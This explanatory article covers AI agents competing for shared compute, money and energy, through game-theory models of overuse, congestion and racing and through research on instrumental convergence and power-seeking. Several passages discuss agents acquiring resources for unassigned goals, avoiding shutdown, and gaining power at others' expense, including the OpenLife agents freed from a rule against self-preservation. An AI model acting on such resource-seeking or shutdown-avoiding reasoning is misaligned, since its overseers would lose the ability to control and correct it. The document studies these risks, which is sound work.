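# Autonomous AI agents competing for shared compute, money and energy

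## What it means for AI agents to acquire resources for themselves

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions, such as running code, sending messages or paying for services. Every agent needs processors to run on, money to rent them and electricity to power them. Usually a person or a company supplies and pays for all of this. If many agents instead obtain these resources for their own continued use, they may draw on the same supply. People who share fisheries, irrigation canals and roads can together exhaust or clog them, even when each person behaves sensibly. Whether populations of AI agents would do the same is still partly a theoretical question, but researchers have also begun to test it in experiments.

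Suppose five agents operate in one city. One translates manuals for paying customers, one sells illustrations, one trades small sums on a prediction market, and two run delivery robots. Each pays its bills from its own wallet. All five rent processors from the same cloud company and pay for access to the same language model, and the two robots recharge at the same post. One afternoon, the translator and the illustrator both send a burst of requests to the model at the same time. The provider rejects some, and both agents spend time and money retrying. The second robot reaches the charging post, finds the first one plugged in, and waits with a parcel on board. These delays occur even though no agent has malfunctioned or attacked another.

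The scene is invented, but parts of it exist. According to Choo, a reporter for the trade outlet DigitalToday, the payments company Circle announced in February 2026 that a robot had paid a charging station's fee without human involvement. This was the company's own demonstration with one robot, and making a payment is still far from earning the money to cover it.

### For whom an agent acquires

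An agent may acquire resources for a user, for its own upkeep, or for a goal that nobody gave it. People often treat these cases as the same, but the evidence for each is very different.

AI agents today usually acquire resources for their users, as when a coding agent rents a larger server to finish a job or an assistant buys a train ticket. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes present agents as dependent on their operators for accounts, computing power and means of payment. An operator can easily stop such an agent by ending its process or withdrawing its credentials. These agents can still compete hard. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two assistants that try to book the same holiday lodging for the same date, each for its own user. One might pay the other to give way.

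An agent acquires resources for its own upkeep when it runs an ongoing business and spends the proceeds on its own operation. The crypto newsletter Bankless described an open-source agent template, Conway's Automaton, that checks its wallet at intervals, spends less when the balance runs low and stops when the balance reaches zero. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that agents rent processor time and hire other agents with their own funds. Successful examples are much harder to find than designs. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) ran six agents on their own budgets for about twelve weeks. None earned enough to keep going, though one sold a book for $5, and from May the researchers kept all six running on an allowance of $15 a day.

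An agent acquires resources for a goal nobody gave it when, for example, it gathers processors to serve an end that no developer, owner or user set. Some cases are harder to classify. The OpenLife agents tried to maintain themselves, but the researchers had invited this by deleting a default instruction that forbade self-preservation and resource acquisition, and by telling the agents that they were artificial life. An agent that seizes extra processors to finish a job for its user is pursuing an assigned goal by an unapproved method. Isolated incidents of unapproved taking are on record, but a lasting population of agents that gather resources for their own ends remains a projection. Masumori and colleagues saw no attempt at what they call resource capture, but they add that this does not guarantee safety, because humans metered every resource and could halt any agent.

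An AI agent acquires resources for itself when it keeps them for its own continued operation or goals instead of handing them to a user. It may use them for upkeep or for goals nobody gave it, so acquiring resources for itself does not by itself imply rebellion.

Researchers disagree about how common such agents will become. Yang and Zhai (2025), in *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics*, distinguish agents built to help humans from agents built to survive, which would seek energy for themselves and compete with people for computing power. They expect the helpers to predominate, because survival-driven agents offer little economic value and pose considerable risk. Qu and colleagues give a reason to doubt the claim about economic value, since a developer could release agents that pay their own costs and send any surplus above a set threshold to a wallet the developer shares. The economic argument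 therefore seems to count against agents whose only purpose is survival, but much less against self-funding agents in general. Tomašev and colleagues expect agents that operate independently of individual humans to outnumber personal assistants, though that group would also include agents owned by companies.

### Compute, money and energy

Compute means processor time, memory and model calls, which are requests to a language model that usually runs on someone else's machines. Many agents therefore pay for each step of reasoning, and they also pay while idle. One OpenLife agent at first woke every five minutes throughout the night, at a few cents each time, and spent most of its daily budget on waking up and going back to sleep. Qu and colleagues divide an agent's running costs into model calls, outside tools, rented servers and storage, transaction fees, and waste from failures and retries.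 An agent funds itself when its expected revenue at least covers the total. When agents share a service, a burst of requests from one can force another to pay for retries.

An agent can use money to buy compute and energy, though not in every case. Because an agent has no legal identity, it has trouble opening a bank account. Many designs therefore rely on cryptocurrency wallets, where whoever holds the key controls the funds. Phone verification and CAPTCHAs block some purchases. Even an agent with plenty of money stops running if its cloud provider closes its account.

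Energy mostly reaches an agent through compute. The cloud company buys the electricity that a software agent uses and includes the cost in its prices. Only agents that control devices, such as robots, vehicles or batteries, need to consider energy separately. Tomašev and colleagues imagine one robot asking another to do a task nearby and paying it for the time and energy consumed. An electricity shortage would therefore make processors more expensive or scarcer for most agents, while only a few would run out of battery power.

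### Private goods and common-pool resources

Whether the agents in the city get in one another's way depends more on the terms on which they use a resource than on what the resource is. The two features that matter are whether the supplier can keep people out and whether each unit one user takes is lost to everyone else. A sandwich in a shop has both features, so economists call it a private good. Fish in an open lake are a common-pool resource, or commons, because each fish caught is lost to the other boats but keeping those boats away is difficult.

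Rented processors and metered electricity are private goods. The cloud company assigns a processor to the customer who pays for it, nobody else can use it during that hour, and the bill gives the agent a reason to stop when it has finished. (How far prices can keep a crowd of agents in check is a large question of its own.)

Agents also use many resources that have no such price. Suppose twenty agents work under one company account with a monthly quota of model calls. Outsiders cannot use the quota, but nothing stops one of the twenty from using most of it, so it is a commons for them. A free web service, such as a public map server, accepts requests from anyone, and each request takes some of the server's time. Any device in range may transmit on an open radio channel, and two that transmit at once can garble each other's signals. A queue that is free to join is similar, because places near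 the front are scarce.

The terms of access to a resource can change while the resource stays the same. Tesla opened its charging network to other users five years ago, but *Tesla is building Superchargers only its robotaxis can use* (Popa, 2026) reports that the company now plans sites for its own driverless taxis alone. Either the owner or the law can decide whether a charger is open to everyone or only to one fleet, and Popa notes that Europe wrote public access into law. Tomašev and colleagues discuss turning a shared pool of computing power and high-priority task slots into a market, in which every user gets the same amount of a virtual currency and the users' agents bid. They concede that a more capable agent may bid more cleverly, so equal budgets need not produce equal results.

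A resource can be private at one level and common at another. If several robots charge at a single parking bay behind a supermarket, each pays for the electricity it uses, so the electricity is a private good, but the bay is common because it goes to whichever robot arrives first.

### How sharing goes wrong

Overuse means drawing on a shared stock faster than is best for the users as a group, in the worst case until it is gone. If every household in a village waters its garden from one well through a dry June, the well may be empty in August, when they all need drinking water. Likewise, the twenty agents on one account would overuse their monthly quota if they used it up by the tenth.

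Congestion is a loss of service that occurs when too many users ask for a resource at the same moment. It leaves the capacity intact, so a motorway that is jammed at eight in the morning is empty at midnight. A round or moment in which demand exceeds capacity is called an overload. Spreading the same demand over the day relieves congestion, but it does not fix overuse, such as a well that has been pumped dry.

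Racing means spending time or money to reach a prize first when doing so adds little or nothing to the prize. If one fan arrives at a box office at midnight to queue for the next day's tickets, others have a reason to come at ten, and they all lose sleep without increasing the number of tickets. Agents could lose money in the same way by renting faster processors to beat one another to a booking.

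An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on others rather than on the user whose choice caused it, such as smoke from a neighbour's barbecue. Tomašev and colleagues count the carbon footprint of running AI agents among the externalities of an agent economy. Yang and Zhai give a clearer example in a thought experiment in which a city must decide whether to clear a green space for a large charging station. An agent that does not breathe and has no home nearby need not consider air quality or residents' comfort, and would mainly notice that it could operate more freely.

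A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no participant would gain by changing only its own. When everyone at a concert stands, nobody sees better by sitting down, so everyone keeps standing, although they would all see as well, and more comfortably, if everyone sat. An equilibrium is therefore not necessarily a good outcome, and users of a commons can settle into overuse in the same way without any of them making an error.

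Instrumental convergence is the thesis that some means, such as resources and survival, help with so many goals that agents with very different goals would seek them. For example, people who hope to open a bakery, sail round the world or enter parliament all do well to start by saving money. The thesis concerns what an agent would have reason to seek, and only observation can show whether a particular system acts on that reason. It implies that a translator, an illustrator and a delivery robot have reason to draw on the same supplies, even though their purposes have nothing in common.

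### Agents that use or manage a commons

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), published by the Cooperative AI Foundation, is the broadest survey of what can go wrong between agents. It has more than forty authors, not all of whom endorse every claim. It sorts failures into miscoordination, where agents with the same goal get in each other's way; conflict, where agents with different goals miss an outcome that would have been better for some and worse for none; and collusion, where agents cooperate against someone else's interests. The ruin of common resources counts as conflict.

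Social dilemmas, in which selfish incentives diverge from the collective good, existed long before AI. Technical, legal and social obstacles normally stop people from pursuing every small advantage, but an AI agent can get around some of them with almost no effort. In a low-stakes case, an assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. Diners could already do this by telephone, but hardly anyone had the patience.

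They then turn to companies, which might soon deploy agents that "either use or manage common resources", including communication networks, web services, roads and natural resources. They warn that without ways to govern these agents, the resources could quickly run out or become inaccessible to all but a few powerful actors. Resources run out when the agents using them take too much, but whoever manages a resource can restrict access even when there is plenty left, and a limit on how much each agent takes would not prevent that.

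The evidence for the warning is limited. The paper cites simulations in which language models shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution and often ruined it, but it reports no real commons that AI agents have exhausted. It argues that miscoordination should ease as agents get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. Conflict may get worse as agents become more capable, because it stems from incentives, and a more capable agent serves its user's side of the dilemma more effectively.

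Agents can therefore overuse a shared resource even if each one faithfully serves its user. Hammond and colleagues point out that aligning each agent with its principal, the person or body it acts for, does not prevent conflict between principals whose interests diverge. Agents that act on their own behalf would worsen the problem mainly because there would be no operator to see the bill and cut the budget.

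Because a few companies build the most capable models, many agents may run on nearly the same one, and Hammond and colleagues warn that this could lead to shared failures. The danger for a commons is that similar agents make the same decision at the same time because they share a model, a prompt or a signal, much as drivers who follow one navigation app all turn into the same side street. But Hammond and colleagues also cite decision theorists who think similarity can help. An agent that expects its near-copies to choose as it does may reason that if it holds back, so will they. Whether similarity helps or harms probably depends on whether the agents need to do the same thing, such as sparing a fish stock, or different things, such as arriving at a charging post at different hours.

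The paper suggests that AI systems might help to monitor agreements or mediate disputes, and that agents might learn to reward one another for restraint. But it considers an intervention unlikely to help where self-interested companies develop their agents separately if it requires every agent to use the same learning method or rewrites the agents' objectives. As of early 2025, according to the paper, the methods for teaching agents to reward restraint had worked only in fairly simple games, and nobody had applied them to agents built on language models or to real services.

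## Game models of many users of one scarce resource

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its models of shared resources are much older than AI agents, and they assume that each user knows the rules and picks whatever earns it the most. Language models may not behave this way, so the results below give the size of the loss only if they do. The models also make it easy to check which changes in the situation would reduce that loss.

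### Overuse: a pool and a fishery

Suppose n agents draw on one pool and take X units in total. Each unit is worth 12 − X to the agent that holds it, so its value falls as total use rises. An agent that takes x units earns x(12 − X). Together the agents earn X(12 − X), which reaches its maximum of 36 when X is 6.

Two agents could take 3 units each and earn 18 each. If one of them takes 4 instead, total use rises to 7 and each unit earns 5, so that agent earns 20 and the other earns 15. The first agent gains 2 but reduces the other's earnings by 3, which is an externality. An agent does best by taking half of whatever the others leave of the 12 units. In the Nash equilibrium, where every agent does this at once, each takes 12/(n+1), total use is 12n/(n+1), and joint earnings are 144n/(n+1)². Two agents then take 4 each and earn 32 together, not far below the 36 they would earn by taking 3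 each. Eleven agents take 1 each and earn 11 together. *Nash Equilibria and Pareto Efficient Outcomes*, a chapter of lecture notes, solves the same game for a pool of size 1 and shows that as the number of users grows, their joint earnings approach zero and their use approaches the whole pool.

The game fits computing naturally. *Basic Concepts in Game Theory* (Cominetti, 2020) describes senders who share one communication channel, where each sender's data loses value as total traffic rises. The game also fits companies that sell the same product, since each extra unit one company makes lowers the price for all of them. Customers benefit from this overproduction because they pay less, so restraint among the users of a resource can come at someone else's expense.

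In this game nothing carries over from one day to the next, but in a fishery the fish left one year determine the next year's stock. Take a lake that holds at most 100 tonnes of fish, a stock that doubles each year up to that limit, and ten boats. If each boat lands 5 tonnes a year, 50 remain and grow back to 100, and this can continue indefinitely. If each lands 6, only 40 remain, which grow to 80. The next catch of 60 leaves 20, which grow to 40, and in the third year the boats empty the lake. They have caught 160 tonnes in three years, 10 more than if each had landed 5 a year, but have nothing left to catch. Even if nine boats land 5 tonnes and only one lands 6, the lake is empty in the sixth year unless some boats reduce their catch, because the stock's shortfall below 100 tonnes more than doubles every year.

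Fishery economists usually prefer a rule in which growth slows as the lake fills. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues use it in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* for a simulated stock shared by AI agents. Growth in a round is rR(1 − R/K), where R is the stock left after the harvest, K is the most the lake can hold and r is the growth rate when fish are few. With K at 100 and r at 1, a remaining stock of 50 adds 25 tonnes, while a stock of 90 or 10 adds only 9. The best lasting catch is then 25 tonnes a year, half the best lasting catch in the doubling lake.

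In their simulation, the catch from a given effort also falls as the stock shrinks, which slows depletion. Nothing similar slows the use of a shared monthly quota of model calls, because the last call is as easy to make as the first. But the quota refills each month however quickly its users exhausted it, so it cannot collapse permanently.

The number of boats need not stay at ten either. Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, traced most of the problems of fishing to the sea's lack of economic rent, which is income beyond the cost of boats and crews. The lecture notes *Rent dissipation and Regulation* (2013) explain that whoever lands one more fish gets the gain while everyone shares the cost of a thinner stock, so new effort enters an open fishery until no gain is left.

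### Congestion: two routes and a crowded bar

Roughgarden and Tardos (2007), in *Introduction to the Inefficiency of Equilibria*, start from an example the economist Pigou discussed in 1920. A large crowd travels from one place to another by either of two routes. One is long but never crowded, and always takes an hour. On the other, the delay in hours equals the share of the crowd that uses it, so it takes half an hour if half of them choose it and an hour if they all do.

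The crowdable route never takes more than an hour, so nobody can do worse by taking it. Everyone therefore takes it, and everyone needs an hour. If half the travellers took the long route instead, they would still need an hour, but the others would need only half an hour. The average would be 3/4 of an hour, the lowest any split can achieve. The ratio of the average travel time at equilibrium to the best possible average is 1 ÷ 3/4, or 4/3. Computer scientists call this ratio the price of anarchy (when a game has several equilibria, they use the worst).

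Roughgarden and Tardos report that selfish choice makes the average delay at most 4/3 of the optimum in any network, however large, where delay rises in a straight line with traffic. With other kinds of delay, this ratio has no upper limit. Many servers, for example, respond quickly until they are nearly full and then slow down sharply. If the delay in hours on the route that slows with traffic is the share of users raised to the tenth power, the equilibrium still takes an hour. The best split sends about 79% of users that way and averages about 0.28 hours, so selfish choice takes three and a half times as long.

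Travellers in the routes example can see which choice is better, but people in the El Farol problem cannot, because the better choice depends on what everyone else is about to do. *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (Arthur, 1994) named the problem after a bar in Santa Fe. Each week 100 people decide separately whether to go, and the evening is pleasant only if fewer than 60 turn up. They know only past attendance. Any forecast they all share will turn out wrong, since if everyone expects a quiet night, everyone goes.

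Arthur simulated 100 agents, each with its own handful of forecasting rules, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks". Each agent acted on whichever of its rules had been most accurate lately. Average attendance settled at 60, though attendance kept swinging from week to week and the rules in use kept changing. He left the reader to consider what would happen if all the agents had the same rules. If they all expect last week's attendance to repeat and last week was quiet, all 100 come this week, none come the next, and all 100 come the week after.

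Challet and Zhang, in *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game*, reduced the problem to what is now called the minority game. An odd number of players each pick side A or side B, and those on the less popular side win a point. With 1,001 players, up to 500 can win in a round. If all but one pick the same side, only one player wins and 499 possible points are lost, so larger swings in attendance mean more waste. The simulated players chose by looking up the last few results in fixed tables of moves. Attendance swung less when players had longer memories, but giving each player more tables generally made results worse, because players kept switching to whichever table had just done well. According to *Evolution in Minority Games I. Games with a Fixed Strategy Space*, when memory is short relative to the number of players, past results contain nothing that would help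 anyone predict the next minority.

Agents can also choose at random instead of forecasting demand. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) treats the bar as a supply of compute, energy or bandwidth that can serve C requests at once. It compares language models with agents that each make a request with probability C/n, where n is the number of agents. In the bar example, each person goes with probability 0.6, so attendance averages 60 and typically differs from that by about 5. Slight overloads remain common, and agents can avoid most of them only by making requests less often, which leaves some capacity idle.

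Agents that maximize their own scores may not settle on this rule. With three agents and room for one, asking with probability 1/3 overloads the service in 26% of rounds. But suppose each agent earns a point for asking when the service is not overloaded, or for not asking when it is. If all three then ask with probability 1/2, none can gain by changing its own probability, and they overload the service in half the rounds.

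### Racing: spending to win a prize

The economist Gordon Tullock introduced the standard model of a race, in which n agents compete for a prize worth V. Each agent chooses how much to spend, none gets its money back, and an agent's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. *The theory of contests*, a survey by Corchón, applies models of this kind to lobbying, lawsuits and war.

Suppose two agents compete for a prize of 100, and each agent's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If both spend 1, each expects to gain 50 − 1 = 49. If one spends 9 while the other spends 1, the higher spender wins nine times in ten and expects to gain 90 − 9 = 81. Both agents have this incentive to spend more, until each spends 25 and neither can gain by changing its spending. With n agents and a prize of V, each spends V(n−1)/n² at this point, for a total of V(n−1)/n. For a prize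 of 100, two agents spend 50 in total, ten spend 90 and a hundred spend 99. Each of the ten spends 9 for a one-in-ten chance at 100, and expects to gain 1.

Races waste more when being slightly ahead counts for more. In one model, each agent's chance of winning depends on its spending raised to a power greater than 1, so doubling its spending more than doubles its weight. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) states that when the power is 2 or more, even two agents together spend, on average, as much as the prize is worth.

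 A stock trader who pays for a connection a few microseconds faster than a rival's is in a race of roughly this kind.

The total waste does not always depend on how many users compete. In *Search Contests* (2026), players pay for each draw in a search for the best find, and their total search costs equal the prize however many take part. For a prize of 100, two players spend 50 each and ten spend 10 each. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) proves that total spending stays below the value of the prize when a contest runs over several rounds, though the guaranteed gap between the two shrinks as the shortest possible contest gets longer.

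Agents in a race spend more in total when they can see each other's spending. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (Hinnosaar, 2018) compares agents that spend in secret with agents that move one after another and see all earlier spending. An early mover spends extra to discourage later ones, who cut their own spending by less than that extra amount. Five agents moving in sequence therefore spend more in total than 24 moving at once. When agents pay from wallets on a public ledger, this is a reason to hide bids until the race is over.

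Corchón distinguishes contests that produce nothing of value, which a planner would stop, from valuable contests such as research, which the planner might subsidise.

### What the group loses, and whether it comes back

| | Overuse | Congestion | Racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | the stock and its future yield | service during the crush | the effort spent |
| Recovery | slow, and impossible from zero | as soon as demand falls | the prize survives, the spending is gone |
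| More agents | joint earnings fall towards zero | more overload unless capacity grows too | spending approaches the full prize |
| More capacity | higher earnings, same fraction lost | can remove the loss entirely | a bigger prize draws more spending |

Adding capacity works best against congestion. If the route that can get crowded is made twice as wide, its delay in hours is half the share of users who take it. Everyone then takes it and needs half an hour, and no other split would be better. Doubling the pool from 12 to 24 raises the total earnings of eleven agents from 11 to 44, but the best possible total rises from 36 to 144, so they still lose about 70% of it. Ten agents competing for a prize of 200 spend a total of 180 on the contest.

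Adding capacity in the wrong place can even do harm. The course notes for the University of Toronto's *Social and Information Networks* (2022) give an example with roads. Two routes each have one stretch that slows with traffic and one that always takes an hour, in opposite order. Drivers split evenly between the routes, and everyone's journey takes an hour and a half. Then a shortcut that takes no time is built between the two stretches that slow with traffic. Everyone takes it, both stretches fill up, and the journey takes two hours.

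More agents can make demand on a shared service easier to plan for, if they act independently. When 10,000 agents each decide independently whether to ask for one of 6,000 places, demand typically differs from its average by about 49, or under 1% of capacity. With 100 agents and 60 places, the difference is about 8% of capacity.

### Repeated play as a route to restraint

All these games change when the same agents meet repeatedly, because an agent that takes too much now can expect the others to respond later. In the pool example, two agents could each take 3 as long as the other does, and 4 forever after any breach. An agent that breaks this arrangement does best by taking 4.5, which earns it 20.25 that round instead of 18. It then earns 16 in every later round, so it gains 2.25 once and loses 2 per round afterwards. Keeping to 3 is at least as profitable if the chance that another round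 follows is at least 9/17, or about 53%.

Cooperation is harder to sustain in larger groups. Among eleven agents sharing a pool, one that cheats gains 7.4 immediately and loses only 2.3 in each later round, so cooperation holds only if the probability of another round is at least 77%. Among a hundred agents, it must be at least 96%. Cooperation is even harder to sustain in a race for a single prize. If ten agents agree to spend nothing and let luck decide the winner, any one of them can win the whole prize by spending a penny, so the probability of another round must be at least 91%, compared with 75% for ten agents sharing a pool.

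Speed helps here. For agents that meet every second, with one chance in a thousand each time that the game ends, the same arithmetic allows restraint among nearly four thousand users of the pool. This is the best news the models contain for software agents, but it depends on conditions that may fail:

- The others must notice the breach before it has done its damage. A boat that can empty the lake in one night has nothing to fear from next year's retaliation, and an agent that can use up a monthly quota in a minute is in the same position.
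- The cheat must still be there, under the same name, when the response comes.
- The agents must settle on restraint in the first place. Taking 4 each in every round is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, and repetition does nothing by itself to move agents away from it.

Threatening to ruin the pool for everyone is also a crude punishment. The best-known successful strategy is gentler, beginning with cooperation and then copying the opponent's last move. A program that used it won Robert Axelrod's contest for computer programs, which the survey *Complex Systems* (2011) describes as a famous event in game theory. The strategy works between two players, but in a group of eleven, anyone who retaliates by taking more also hurts the nine who cooperated.

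Fines avoid this, because they fall only on the cheat. In the simulation by Gupta and colleagues, each agent may give up some of its own payoff to inspect one randomly chosen peer and punish it for exceeding the group's limit. If all the agents in an eleven-agent pool game inspect under this rule, at least one of them checks a given cheat about 65% of the time. A fine of 12 then takes 7.8 from the cheat on average, more than the 7.4 it gained, so restraint is the better choice even in the last round. But because inspecting lowers an agent's own payoff, each would rather leave it to the others.

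### Where software agents differ from the textbook player

In the bar problem, copies that choose alike only do harm. Mori and Johnson give a formula in which the variance of demand from n agents grows by a factor of 1 + (n−1)ρ, where ρ measures how far any two agents' choices agree, from 0 for independent choices to 1 for identical ones. With 100 agents and a ρ of only 0.1, the factor is 10.9, and typical swings around 60 grow from 5 to 16. A large population doesn't remove the problem, since 10,000 agents with the same ρ stray by about 26% of capacity instead of under 1%. Challet and Zhang saw something similar in the minority game. When they repeatedly replaced the worst player with an exact clone of the best, the population wasted far more than before.

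In the pool game, being identical helps the agents only if they take it into account. Eleven copies that each treat the others' choices as fixed will take 1 unit each and earn 11 together, as strangers would. If each copy instead assumes that the others will take the same amount as it does, it expects to earn x(12 − 11x) from taking x units. Its best choice is then 6/11 of a unit, and together the copies earn the full 36. Decision theorists disagree about whether an agent should reason this way. In the bar game, the copies would need some way to act differently from one another, such as separate random draws or serial numbers that put them on a rota.

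Cheap entry makes matters worse in all three models. Suppose an agent costs 1 a round to run. Agents then join the pool until there are eleven, each earning just enough to cover its upkeep. If the cost falls to 0.01, the number rises to 119, but the group is no better off because upkeep still uses up everything the pool yields. Owners also have a reason to run more agents. When two owners run one agent each, both earn 16. If one owner runs two agents that each look after their own earnings, the three agents take 3 each, and that owner gets 18 while the other gets 9. The other owner then does better by also running two, which leaves both with about 11.5. Adding a software agent may take only a single command, whereas adding a fishing boat takes a loan and a crew.

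Players in textbook models cannot bind themselves, but a program might be able to, for instance by locking up a deposit that it loses if it takes too much. If all n agents bind themselves to taking 6/n each, this solves the pool problem. A promise by one agent alone can make the problem worse. If one of two agents visibly and irrevocably commits to taking 6 units, the other's best response is to take 3. The first then earns 18 and the second 9, for a total of 27 instead of the 32 they would earn without the commitment. Hinnosaar finds the same advantage in races, where those who can commit earlier spend more and earn more. Agents able to make binding promises could therefore race to be the first to make one.

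## Theory of resource seeking when many agents do it at once

The pool, fishery and race models all assume users who want more than they have. That is easy to accept for people with bills to pay, but a program that translates manuals has no obvious reason to want a second server. The usual explanation is instrumental convergence, but the work that developed that thesis mostly considered one powerful agent with no others planning against it. Theorists have done much less work on what happens when other agents are seeking resources too.

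### Why a single agent would want more

In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would by default have reasons to acquire computing power and amass resources. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote more generally that some things raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives the usual list, which includes survival, resources, information and keeping one's own goals unchanged. For example, an agent that wants to fetch coffee has a reason to stay switched on, because it can't fetch anything once it is off. An agent that has to prove a hard theorem would get further with more processors.

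Bostrom's "and so" needs more support, because an agent won't necessarily pursue resources that would help it. Thorstad (2026) draws this distinction in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He says money would serve many of his own goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An artificial agent might have scruples too, or might be content with what it has. So more resources can be useful to every agent in a city even if few of them will go after more.

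### POWER, a measure of what an agent could do

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned the thesis into mathematics. Their agent moves step by step among a finite number of states, and its goal is a reward function R, which gives each state a number. A reward t steps away counts γ^t times its face value, where γ lies between 0 and 1 and is close to 1 for a patient agent. V*(s) is the largest discounted total that the agent can collect starting from state s. An outsider doesn't know which goal the agent will have, so the definition averages over many:

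POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average over goals of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward the agent gets for starting in state s, and the factor in front converts the total to a reward per step.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A switched-off agent stays in one state forever, so its POWER is the average reward there, 1/2. An agent that can choose the better of two states and stay there has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. With n states to choose from, POWER is n/(n+1). Each added state raises POWER by less than the one before, and going from ten to eleven raises it from 0.909 to 0.917.

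POWER depends on which goals go into the average. If the only goal is to be off, an agent has the most POWER when it is off. Turner and colleagues avoid this dependence by counting the goals for which each action is optimal. They take any reward function and reassign its values among the states in every possible way. If the options after turning right include a relabelled copy of all the options after turning left, and the two routes never rejoin, then turning right is optimal for at least as many of these shuffled goals as turning left. For example, if left leads to shutdown and right leads to a room with three places where the agent can stay, shuffling four different rewards among these four end states puts the highest in the room three times out of four. For an agent that cares only about its average reward over an unlimited future, a looser kind of copy is enough, because only the places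 where it can end up matter.

These proofs show that most goals, in this sense of "most", favour staying on and keeping options open, for agents that choose perfectly in a finite world and always know which state they are in. They don't show that agents hoard resources. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that patient agents would tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment", and say that nobody yet understands formally if, when or why such agents would disempower others.

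Thorstad objects to the counting itself. He values helping an old lady across the street far above robbing her, and one shuffle of his values would reverse that preference. This doesn't mean he came close to being a robber, and listing more crimes he might commit doesn't bring him any closer, even though each one adds shuffles that favour crime. Designers and training likewise pick an agent's goals, and the number of shuffles is little evidence of which goals they will pick. He also imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem makes entering it optimal for most goals. Either a change like this solves the shutdown problem, or the number of states an agent can reach is a poor guide to what it will do.

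I find no good reply to this in the counting argument, but there is another route to the thesis that doesn't need it. 

Tarsney ranks positions by what an agent could bring about from each. If extra compute lets an agent do everything it could do before, and also improve its odds of any outcome it might want, then the agent will want the compute whatever its preferences, and will run at least a small risk to get it. He suggests money, energy and compute as examples, but admits that no resource helps with literally every end. He also quotes the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's complaint that this makes the thesis true but dull, because an extra ability is never bad to have if the agent gives up nothing for it. The argument for seeking resources therefore depends on the assumption that agents give up little to get them, and competition from other agents is one of the main things that can make that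 assumption false.

### POWER when others are playing

Jacob Stavrianos, in a project that Turner supervised, extended the definition of power to several players. Each player has a private goal, drawn at random from a distribution that everyone knows, and a strategy that tells it how to act on each goal it might have. A player's power is the best reward it could expect if the others kept their current strategies, averaged over its possible goals.

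His theorem concerns constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same number, so one player's gain is the others' loss. The players' powers add up to at least that number, and their sum equals it exactly when the strategies form a Nash equilibrium. This follows from comparing each player's power with the reward it actually receives. Its power is at least that reward, because it could always keep its current strategy, and the two are equal only if that strategy is already the best it can choose.

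Matching pennies illustrates the theorem. Two players each show heads or tails. One wins a point from the other if the coins match and loses a point if they differ, so the constant is 0. If both choose at random with equal odds, neither can do better than break even, so each has power 0 and the sum is 0. Now suppose one player always shows heads while the other keeps choosing at random. The random player could win every round by always showing the right side, so its power is 1 even while it keeps choosing at random. The player who always shows heads still can't do better than break even against a random opponent, so its power is 0 and the sum is 1. If both always show heads, one player is already winning every round and the other could do so by switching to tails, so each has power 1 and the sum is 2.

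Power in excess of the constant is therefore the opportunity to exploit another player's mistakes. Stavrianos gives the example of chess, where two beginners can both have the power to win because a perfect player who took over either side would beat the other. As players improve, these opportunities disappear. He calls this general tendency power-scarcity, and thinks it fits the idea that agents do not fight over resources until they are fairly advanced.

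Shared resources are rarely constant-sum, though. In the pool game, each agent's power at equilibrium equals what it earns there, so adding agents shrinks the total, from 36 with one agent to 11 with eleven. Total power can also exceed 36, the most the pool can yield. If two agents hold back and take 3 units each, each earns 18 but could earn 20.25 by taking more while the other still takes 3, so their powers add up to 40.5. The excess over 36 is their combined incentive to cheat, and they cannot both gain by acting on it.

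Turner has since added a warning to the top of Stavrianos's write-up because it treats reward functions as goals. He says reward is a signal that alters a system during training and needn't become the system's goal. The theorems describe agents that already have goals and pursue them well, but they don't establish whether training produces such agents.

### Two agents on a grid

Edouard Harris, with help from Simon Suo, measured POWER in small simulated worlds with two agents, one representing a person and the other a powerful AI. The smallest world is a three-by-three grid. Each agent can occupy any cell, which makes 81 joint states, and a goal assigns each joint state a random reward between 0 and 1. The person-agent first learns the best behaviour for each of its goals while the AI moves at random. Harris then freezes that behaviour and trains the AI against it for each pair of goals.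 Finally, he computes the reward each agent can expect from each joint state, averaged over the pairs of goals.

When the two agents always had the same goal, their POWER rose and fell together across the states, with a correlation of 1. The person-agent did slightly better when the AI was in the central cell, which offers the most moves, than when it was there itself. When their goals were unrelated, the correlation was about −0.5, and the person-agent did best in the centre with the AI stuck in a corner. Harris calls this instrumental misalignment by default. He also tried mixtures, in which the agents sometimes drew identical goals and otherwise unrelated ones. The correlation in POWER rose to zero when the correlation between goals reached about 0.2.

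The negative correlation depends heavily on how goals are defined in this world. The agents could occupy the same cell and pass through each other, and neither used anything up. They interfered with each other because every reward depended on both agents' positions, so each move by the AI changed the rewards the person-agent could reach. If each agent's reward had depended only on its own cell, the AI's position would not have affected the person-agent, and the correlation would have been zero.

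Unrelated goals don't produce conflict by themselves. If a universe had two halves that could not affect each other, with one agent in each, neither agent would have a reason to weaken the other, even if each wanted every atom it could get. Two agents that rent from different cloud companies are nearly in this position until both companies bid for the same chips.

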